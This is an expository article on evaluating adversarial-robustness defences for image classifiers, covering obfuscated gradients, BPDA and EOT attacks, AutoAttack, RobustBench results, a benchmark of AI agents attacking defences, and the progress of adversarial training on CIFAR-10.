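### Five warning signs

Obfuscation isn't always obvious from a defence's design, and some of the authors had introduced it unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues list five signs to look for in test results:

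1. One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks. A multi-step attack with full access should always be the stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the extra information must be misleading the attack.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images. An unlimited attacker can replace the picture altogether, so any failure is the attack's fault.
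4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
5. Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate. More freedom should give the attacker more successes.

The detection paper showed the third sign, reporting that an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image never evaded the detector. The detector used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure based on an input's distances to its neighbours. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without repairing that attack. They generated adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, without taking the detector into account. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, almost the same rate as for unaltered images (98%).

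A defence can show none of the five signs and still depend on obfuscated gradients. The first version listed only four tests and stated that every gradient-obfuscating defence its authors knew of failed at least one. The published version more cautiously states that the signs may not cover every case. Other researchers nonetheless began to use the list as a checklist for clearing defences.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, gave a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which had passed the checklist. It combines adversarial training with random noise inside the network. On 100 ImageNet classes with a limit of 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise had 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient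 over 25 draws of the noise (EOT), accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that it may still miss some cases.

### The nine results

The accuracies below are for each defence on its own, although four of them (thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend) were also proposed in combination with adversarial training. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 is practically the same as 8/255. The ℓ2 limits are normalised for image size, so they aren't comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5.

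| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Detection by LID | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
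| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | none found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na and colleagues) | none found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues said in a conference talk that most of the defence papers gave about half their space to testing. However, the defences' authors had relied on attacks that their own designs had disabled.

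### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks. Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow helped to develop, was designed to break that linearity. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds only the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6).

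Ordinary PGD can't change this encoding in small steps, so its designers devised their own attack. A network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. When they also trained it on examples from their attack, it kept 80%, far above the roughly 46% that Madry and colleagues had reported.

In their own results, adversarial examples made on a separate, adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%. This black-box attack was more effective than their white-box one, which was a warning sign.

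To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function close to the encoding. For position k of a code with l levels, they used:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every positive number up to 1 gives the thermometer code. Unlike the code, the first six numbers change whenever the colour value does, so they provide a gradient.

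With this gradient, the attack reduced the network without adversarial training to 1% accuracy at a limit of only 0.015, no better than an ordinary network. The adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy against its designers' own attack but 30% against BPDA (20% in the first version of the 2018 paper). Madry and colleagues' network, which used no encoding, had 47% accuracy.

Adding the encoding to adversarial training therefore made the result worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training attack, which the encoding had weakened, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

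### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet classifier by resizing each 299-by-299 image to a random width of 299 to 330 pixels and placing it at a random position on a blank 331-by-331 square before classifying it. They expected this to disrupt a carefully aligned adversarial change while leaving the subject recognisable.

The method can produce 12,528 combinations of size and position. For their strongest attack, Xie and colleagues picked a small, fixed set of these and looked for one change to the image that would fool the classifier under all of them. This attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on images it had classified correctly before. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible" and thought it "may not even converge".

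Athalye and colleagues found that this attack was weak because it had overfitted to the fixed set, producing changes that worked on the chosen combinations but not on others. EOT can estimate the average gradient at each step from a few random combinations instead of all 12,528. Each estimate is rough, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps, much as they do when a model is trained on small batches of images instead of the whole dataset at each update.

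Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% at a limit of 0.031, and the classifier gave every image the wrong class the attackers had chosen for it. The attackers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws, so a lucky draw can't explain the result.

### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues based their defence, PixelDefend, on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images, unlike those in the training data. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each value of a pixel is given the pixels before it. PixelDefend goes through the image pixel by pixel, replacing values with more probable ones within a set distance of the originals, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about the same as PGD training but without retraining the classifier.

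An attacker would have to backpropagate through thousands of successive evaluations of the PixelCNN to compute the exact gradient. Song and colleagues thought that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation ruled this out.

BPDA makes that calculation unnecessary. Because a purified image differs only slightly from the original, Athalye and colleagues ran PixelDefend in full on the forward pass and treated it as the identity on the backward pass. Each run took a lot of computation, so they tested the attack on a random sample of 500 test images. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%, compared with 95% on clean images. Adding PixelDefend to the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues did not make that network more robust. Researchers have since revived purification with diffusion models, which are much better at modelling images.

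### Why Defense-GAN counts as a partial break

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses nearly the same idea. Its generator G is a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image, in this case a handwritten digit. To classify an image x, the defence searches by gradient descent for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. If the generator can produce only normal digits, the adversarial change should disappear.

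Samangouei and colleagues attacked the defence by following the gradient back through the whole search. Even with no limit on how much it could change each image, the attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of images against their strongest model, another instance of the third warning sign.

Athalye and colleagues first used reparameterisation, searching for an adversarial example among the pictures the generator itself can draw:

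minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the picture close to the original digit. The second, weighted by c, is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer. This search succeeded for every image, with changes averaging about one and a half times the size of those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore draw adversarial digits as well as normal ones. A perfect version of the defence would always find the closest picture the generator can draw, so it would pass these adversarial digits to the classifier unaltered.

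The actual defence uses an approximate search that doesn't always find the closest picture. When it receives one of these adversarial digits, it often settles on a slightly different picture that the classifier labels correctly, so the attack that works against an exact search fails against the actual defence. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the actual defence with BPDA and succeeded on only 45% of images, which is why the table shows 55% accuracy.

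The remaining 55% accuracy was due to errors in the defence's search. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, revised after the 2018 results came out, Jalal and Dimakis (2017) looked for pairs of lists z that give nearly identical pictures but different labels. Their attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%.

### How the defences' authors responded

Athalye and colleagues reproduced each defence's original results against its authors' weaker attacks, shared their findings with those authors, and released all their code. They thank authors from five of the seven affected papers for discussing the work with them. One reservation from those discussions is that the transformation that rebuilds an image from patches of clean images may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it selects the patches.

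WIRED asked several of the authors for comment in March 2018. Bo Li, who worked on the LID paper, accepted the result and said it pointed to problems researchers needed to consider. Zachary Lipton, a co-author of stochastic activation pruning, had not studied the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defence. Yang Song declined to comment because the work was under review at another conference, and Google declined to discuss its own paper. The article also mentions some academic debate over details.

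Two years later came a serious correction about stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off neurons at random as the network runs and is more likely to keep those with large outputs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that Carlini had rebuilt the defence incorrectly. He had left out a step in which the original averages the network's predictions over many random runs. To restore the clean accuracy, he had to draw twice as many neurons per layer as the original design prescribes, which weakened the defence.

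The 2018 attack, though designed for the defence, failed against a correct version of it. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images. A cruder attack, which used adversarial examples made on the same network without the pruning, succeeded on 70%. Dhillon and Carlini then kept the pruning on the forward pass and left it out of the backward pass, as BPDA prescribes, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The original verdict was therefore right, although the experiment behind it was flawed. Dhillon and Carlini add that they would never have found the mistake if both teams had not published their code.

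The paper still won wide acceptance. It received a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* presents its definitions of three kinds of obfuscated gradient as standard.

### What they found about adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues write only that they "believe" PGD training does not cause obfuscated gradients. Their gradient attacks succeeded on many images, as expected if the gradients are informative, but left accuracy at 47%, no lower than Madry and colleagues had reported. They also note that Madry and colleagues had themselves run all the tests for the warning signs. In their talk, they commented "We were not able to break it at all" about the CIFAR-10 model and listed it as a challenge for others.

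The other defence to survive was also a form of adversarial training. Na and colleagues train one network, generate multi-step adversarial examples against it, and add these to the training data for a second network, which otherwise trains on one-step examples that take less computation to generate. They also penalise the second network for giving different outputs on clean and altered versions of an image. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the claimed level here either, but that level was only about 16% at a limit of 0.015, where the network of Madry and colleagues keeps over 70%. The claim held up because Na and colleagues had already tested their defence with a strong attack and reported the poor result.

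Athalye and colleagues had two reservations about PGD training. Earlier work had found adversarial training difficult at the scale of ImageNet, though researchers have since partly overcome this. Also, a network trained only on ℓ∞ examples gains limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

### From survival to robustness

Researchers often cite the 2018 results as evidence that adversarial training really works. Set out in steps, the argument is:

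1. If an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the attack has missed one.
2. In seven of the nine defences, attacks had been missing adversarial examples because of obfuscated gradients.
3. Obfuscated gradients show up in the warning signs, and a skilled attacker who knows the defence can get past them.
4. PGD training shows none of the signs, and skilled attackers who knew everything about it could not lower its reported accuracy.
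5. So most of the images that a PGD-trained network still classifies correctly under attack have no adversarial example within the limit.

One objection is that the attackers put unequal effort into the defences. They designed an attack for nearly every defence they broke, and could stop as soon as it worked. They describe no attack designed for PGD training, which they cover in a few paragraphs. Their three techniques would not have helped much, because a PGD-trained network is an ordinary classifier with no cleaning step, randomness or inner loop. It survived only further gradient descent, the kind of attack it had trained on, not the methods that defeated the other seven.

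The same simplicity also counts in the design's favour, because without such components it has no part that could hide adversarial examples from an attacker. The main remaining worry is that the network has learned to mask its gradients. The 2017 measurements are evidence against this, since PGD lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy more than FGSM did, and white-box attacks lowered it more than examples transferred from a copy. Entrants to the public challenge had also lowered its accuracy by only a few points, so the network's reputation did not depend on three attackers alone.

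If Carlini had implemented stochastic activation pruning correctly in 2018 and tried only the attack he used then, it would have looked like a third surviving defence, although its true accuracy under attack was close to zero. One failed attack by an expert team is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Even so, the results would have revealed a problem, because transferred examples fooled the pruned network more often than the white-box attack did. With the PGD-trained network, the white-box attack succeeds more often than transferred examples do.

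The sample is also small. If two of the nine defences had survived by chance, the probability that they would be the two forms of adversarial training is 1 in 36. That figure overstates the evidence, since nobody named this grouping in advance and one of the two survived mainly because its claims were modest. The strongest version of thermometer encoding also used adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. The nine cases fit the conclusion that adversarial training helps when the attack used in training is strong and nothing in the design obstructs that attack, but they don't show that it makes a reported figure trustworthy.

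The 47% figure is only an upper bound, and the 2018 experiments can't show how far below it the true figure lies. Athalye and colleagues left out defences with proofs, so their study can't show how PGD training compares with them. Its evidence for PGD training is strongest in comparison with the seven defences that failed, which lost most of their reported robustness within weeks of acceptance.

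## Attacks since 2018: AutoAttack, RobustBench and automated attackers

After 2018, it became normal for researchers to design an adaptive attack against their own defence before publishing it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the defences had improved too, they attacked thirteen recent ones and found all thirteen much less robust than claimed.

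### Thirteen more defences

All thirteen defences came from three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues, including Aleksander Mądry, chose them to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one, not just the easy cases. They also contacted the defences' authors. One team did not reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to make gradients useless. Ordinary networks usually pass on all of a layer's positive values, but this one passes on only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are the k largest, which makes the output jump. Between jumps the loss is almost flat, so an attacker can't use the gradient at a single point to find where the loss will rise. The designers reported that an adversarially trained version kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10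 under attacks limited to 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over the area around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. A network of the same design keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The addition therefore cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the attack used in training could no longer find adversarial examples to train on.

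Mixup inference changes only how a trained network classifies an image. It blends the image with 15 others in turn, giving the original a weight of 60%, and averages the network's outputs. Its designers reported that it raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 42.5% to about 57%. Their adaptive attack averaged the changes found by several separate attacks, none of which accounted for the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues accounted for it at every step of their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%. Almost all of the remaining robustness came from the adversarially trained network, and they thought more computation would lower accuracy further.

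A third defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 50% accuracy under attack, but a better attack reduced this to 32%, again below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had also weakened it in 2018.

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one of the thirteen defences to hold. It uses a form of adversarial training to train a separate detector for each class, and none of its parts should obstruct gradients. One version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the score of a wrong class's detector, but this doesn't change the answer if the right detector's score rises just as much. An attack that compared the two scores cut accuracy from 55% to 37%. A defence with informative gradients can therefore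 still look much stronger than it is if the attack optimises the wrong objective.

These attacks used only known techniques. Adapting them to each defence was the hard part, and no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Some of the thirteen evaluations had gone wrong for a more ordinary reason, which was poorly chosen attack settings. One team tested an ensemble of networks with PGD attacks of only ten steps and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Finding errors like this doesn't take an expert, and a standard test with no settings to choose would catch many of them.

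Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built such a test, AutoAttack. It consists of four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, returning each time to the best point found so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, which compares the scores of the classes. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
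3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within the limit.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It sees the network's scores but uses no gradients.

The loss in the second attack is designed to withstand the effect that made defensive distillation look strong. Its basic form is:

L = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

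Here z_y is the network's raw score for the correct class, and the maximum is the highest score of any other class. The scores z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest overall. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a score of 6 for "cat", 5 for "dog", 2 for "bird" and less for everything else. The loss is −(6 − 5)/(6 − 2) = −0.25, and it becomes positive when the score for "dog" exceeds the score for "cat". If a defence multiplies all the scores by 100, the predicted label and this loss stay the same, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish.

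Croce and Hein found this problem in a network from a 2019 paper, which labels 81.30% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.16% with the new loss. Across 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced the average to 48.53%.

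AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. Suppose a network labels ten images correctly, but attack A fools it on images 1 to 3 and attack B fools it on images 3 to 5. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%. Together they fool the network on five different images, which leaves 50%. A researcher who reported the lower of the two separate accuracies would still report 70%.

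Combining attacks also guards against the complete failure of any one of them. On one network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the new loss. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

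### The corrections of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that have no random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than originally reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which had taken 180 restarts of a PGD attack. Croce and Hein also tested six randomised networks, three of them at two perturbation limits. All nine tests gave lower accuracy than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

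Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, 16 had their measured robust accuracy change by less than six percentage points, and the other nine fell by at least 11.5. The first group contains the network of Madry and colleagues and many closely related networks. It even includes the two early fast methods. The free method of Shafahi and colleagues fell from 46.19% to 41.47%, and the one-step method of Wong, Rice and Kolter fell from 46.06% to 43.21%. The second group includes defences that had almost no robustness. One, which tries to keep the classes far apart inside the network, fell from 32.32% to 0.28%.

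The second group also includes several methods whose papers present them as forms of adversarial training. The table compares four of them with the network of Madry and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
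| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

All four newer methods seemed to beat PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy, but under AutoAttack their robust accuracy is 7 to 17 points lower than that of PGD training. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gives robust accuracies close to the reported ones, and changing the loss roughly halves them. The cross-entropy gradient must therefore have been misleading the attack. In three of the four cases, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded more often than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Athalye and colleagues had listed the success of a gradient-free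 attack over a gradient-based one as a warning sign in 2018.

The masking was only partial, since these networks still classify 27% to 37% of images correctly under AutoAttack, whereas an undefended network classifies none correctly. Still, a method can train on adversarial examples and have its robustness overstated by 40 percentage points, so the good record of PGD training doesn't automatically extend to every other form of adversarial training.

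### The 2017 network measured again

Madry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network is the best test of whether a robustness figure can last, because so many people have attacked it. Its accuracy was 45.8% under 20-step PGD in the 2017 paper and 44.04% under AutoAttack in 2020.

The two measurements may not come from exactly the same weights, because clean accuracy is 87.3% in the paper and 87.14% for the network that Croce and Hein tested. They compared their result with 47.04%, the starting figure on the public leaderboard that Madry and colleagues launched in December 2017, which makes the fall exactly three points. Either way, it is much smaller than the falls of 30 points or more for other defences in the same re-evaluation.

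The attacks also give similar results on this network. The three that use gradients left its accuracy at 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75%, and combining all four lowered the best of these results by only 0.24 points, so they must be succeeding on nearly the same images. On the network's public leaderboard, Croce and colleagues found that the best attack beat the second by 0.03 points and the second beat the third by 0.04. They worry that researchers have tuned new attacks to this one network and that such small differences are weak evidence of how good an attack is in general. The tuning is reassuring about the network itself, because people have spent years fitting attacks to it and gained very little.

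AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. Two networks, both trained by a method that makes their robustness provable, give some idea of how large its error might be. On MNIST, robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures on RobustBench are 32.24% and 32.64%. AutoAttack can therefore have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the MNIST test images and 0.40% of the CIFAR-10 test images. However, a network that is easy to analyse may also be easy to attack, so AutoAttack's error could be larger on an ordinary adversarially trained network.

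AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' MNIST network only slightly, from the 89.62% on its own leaderboard to 88.50%. Square Attack alone left 88.56%, while the best gradient attack left 90.57%, so a black-box attack again beat the white-box ones. The thresholds in the network's first layer are a likely reason. A pixel below its threshold has a gradient of zero, even if a large enough change would lift it above. PGD training itself can evidently produce some gradient masking, though in this case it accounted for only about two points.

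Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them, and treats adversarial training as an exception.

### RobustBench's entry rules and warning flag

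If adaptive attacks cannot be automated, a leaderboard that relies on an automatic test needs some way to keep out the defences that the test can't handle. Croce and colleagues did this with three restrictions. To enter RobustBench, a classifier must:

- have gradients that are not zero in general, which excludes defences that round the input, such as thermometer encoding;
- give the same output every time for the same image, which excludes random resizing and other randomised defences;
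- classify an image without running an optimisation loop, which excludes designs like Defense-GAN, with its search for the closest image.

These match the shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Croce and colleagues say that defences without proofs that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness, and that no standard test works reliably across them. Each entry also needs a public paper and the network's weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it later.

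The rules make the scores more trustworthy, but fewer defences qualify. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules if reliable tests appear. For now, a high position shows that a network beats other permitted networks, but not that adversarial training beats randomised defences or purification, which need separate tests.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for defences that follow the rules, so the organisers have two safeguards. Beside the AutoAttack score, the leaderboard lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation, including AutoAttack and attacks that outsiders submit. AutoAttack also gives a warning if Square Attack lowers a network's accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

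The warning came from tests of a version of k-winners-take-all whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed a large overestimate, but its figure was still more than twice the lowest known one.

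### What is in the CIFAR-10 table

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 listed 98 defended networks and one undefended network for comparison. The table has no column for the training method, but judging by titles and notes, about 90 of the 98 use adversarial training, either alone or as a base for other techniques. The count is approximate because some entries combine several ideas.

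The best entry without adversarial training appears to be one that trains the network to keep its loss nearly linear around each image. It ranks 69th, with a robust accuracy of 52.84%. Other entries without adversarial training include one that penalises the curvature of the loss (38.50%) and the CIFAR-10 network with a proof (32.64%).

Four entries have almost no robustness:

| Approach | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
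|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian adversarial regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Clustering training (ClusTR) | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The networks in the first four rows come from published or publicly posted papers proposing defences, but against AutoAttack they are hardly more robust than an undefended network. All four defences try to give the network some desirable internal property in the hope that this will make it robust.

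The share of about 90 in 98 overstates the case for adversarial training, because researchers who expect it to work will mostly develop and submit versions of it, and the entry rules exclude some of its competitors. The ranking is stronger evidence. Researchers had good reason to submit any permitted alternative that could beat adversarial training, but by 2026 none had come near the best entries, which reach about 74%.

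### Where AutoAttack was too generous

For 82 of the 98 entries, the AutoAttack score and the best known score are the same, which may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. The 16 entries where the scores differ are more informative, because somebody did test those models with a stronger attack.

Eleven of the 16 are adversarially trained networks without an added component. Their designers had run another attack besides AutoAttack, and it lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points. A twelfth entry, a mixture of two classifiers, fell by 0.37 points. The remaining four, which fell by 2 to 11 points, are k-winners-take-all, a network with a Stable Neural ODE component, and two entries that use the MeanSparse operator.

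The last three were built on adversarially trained networks that have their own places in the table, which makes it possible to see what the additions contributed:

| Addition | Original network, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
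| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Each addition improved the original network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone. Under the strongest known attacks, however, all three networks with additions score lower than the originals. For the Stable Neural ODE, combining AutoAttack's adversarial examples with ones made for the original network was enough to reverse the result. For MeanSparse, the lower score came from Auto-PGD with BPDA, the substitute-gradient technique from 2018. The networks with additions faced more kinds of attack than the originals did, so the table doesn't prove that the additions reduced robustness. But it gives no evidence that they helped, and the apparent gains fit the pattern of k-winners-take-all and mixup inference.

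RobustBench flags the Stable Neural ODE's AutoAttack score as potentially unreliable. It does not flag either MeanSparse score, although both were more than two points too high. The flag appears only when a black-box attack outperforms the gradient attacks, so it can miss other kinds of error.

These 16 cases suggest that the leaderboard's AutoAttack score for a plain adversarially trained network is accurate to a fraction of a point, at least against the attacks tried since. If a network has an unusual component, a gain of one or two points on AutoAttack may not be real.

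### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues had argued that attacking a new defence takes human judgement. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr co-wrote, tests whether AI agents built on language models can break published defences. Each agent receives a defence's paper and code, and has to produce images that fool the defence. Checking the result only requires running the defended classifier on those images.

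In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain how they collected the defences. They started from 612,495 papers, almost everything posted to a preprint server over ten years, and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might propose a defence. They then selected by hand 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would no longer run, even after a few hours of work. This left 46 papers and 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one implementation. They added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, where defences from the literature are rewritten to be as simple and readable as possible.

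The best combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were nearly level on the teaching versions, at 75% and 79%, but on the real ones they broke 13% and 30%. The real implementations are harder partly because research code is often messy and poorly documented, and an agent has to understand the program before it can attack the defence.

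Successful attacks on some of these defences had already been published and could have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this exposure helped much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. They also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not settle whether a defence works, because they may have run some defences in a simplified form or with poor settings.

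The benchmark reveals little about adversarial training, because its makers deliberately included only one or a few versions of it. The dozens of variants differ in how the developer trains the network, but they all produce an ordinary network, so an attack that works on one will very probably work on the others. Including them all would have tested the same skill many times. The 37% therefore describes a varied collection of defences, many of which depend on a special component. It is not an estimate of how often an agent can break an adversarially trained network.

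Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. In March 2026, the newest model listed on the results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best result on the real implementations had risen from 21% in the March 2025 version to 37% in the conference version that July, so the published figures probably understate what current agents could do.

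## CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74%, and the predicted ceiling

The network that Madry and colleagues trained in 2017 correctly labels 44.04% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. By 2024 the best adversarially trained network reached 73.71%. Both networks trained on PGD examples, so the core of the method has hardly changed. Most of the gain came from more training images and larger networks, and some came from stopping training sooner.

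The table gives milestones from RobustBench. A WideResNet-34-10 is a residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width.

| Year | Main change | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
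| 2020 | Early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Weight perturbation | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| 2020 | Larger network, better settings | WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Better diffusion model | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | More computation, better balanced | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

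Several things usually change from one row to the next, so the difference between two figures doesn't isolate the effect of a single improvement. Some of the source papers contain better-controlled comparisons.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks eventually get worse on new images as training continues, while ordinary networks usually do not. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Madry and colleagues and tracked accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after epoch 100, when they cut the learning rate (which sets the size of the weight updates). It dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the training images kept falling.

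They named this robust overfitting. It is more gradual than catastrophic overfitting, and it affects PGD training as well as one-step training.

Their remedy is early stopping. The developer holds back 1,000 training images, measures robust accuracy on them during training, and keeps the weights that score highest. On a smaller network this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the 53.3% from choosing the weights using the test set itself.

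The discovery made some newer methods look less impressive. TRADES, a variant of PGD training with a different loss, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under 20-step PGD, apparently a large improvement on the 2017 result, but that figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy was 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same kind of network and the same attack.

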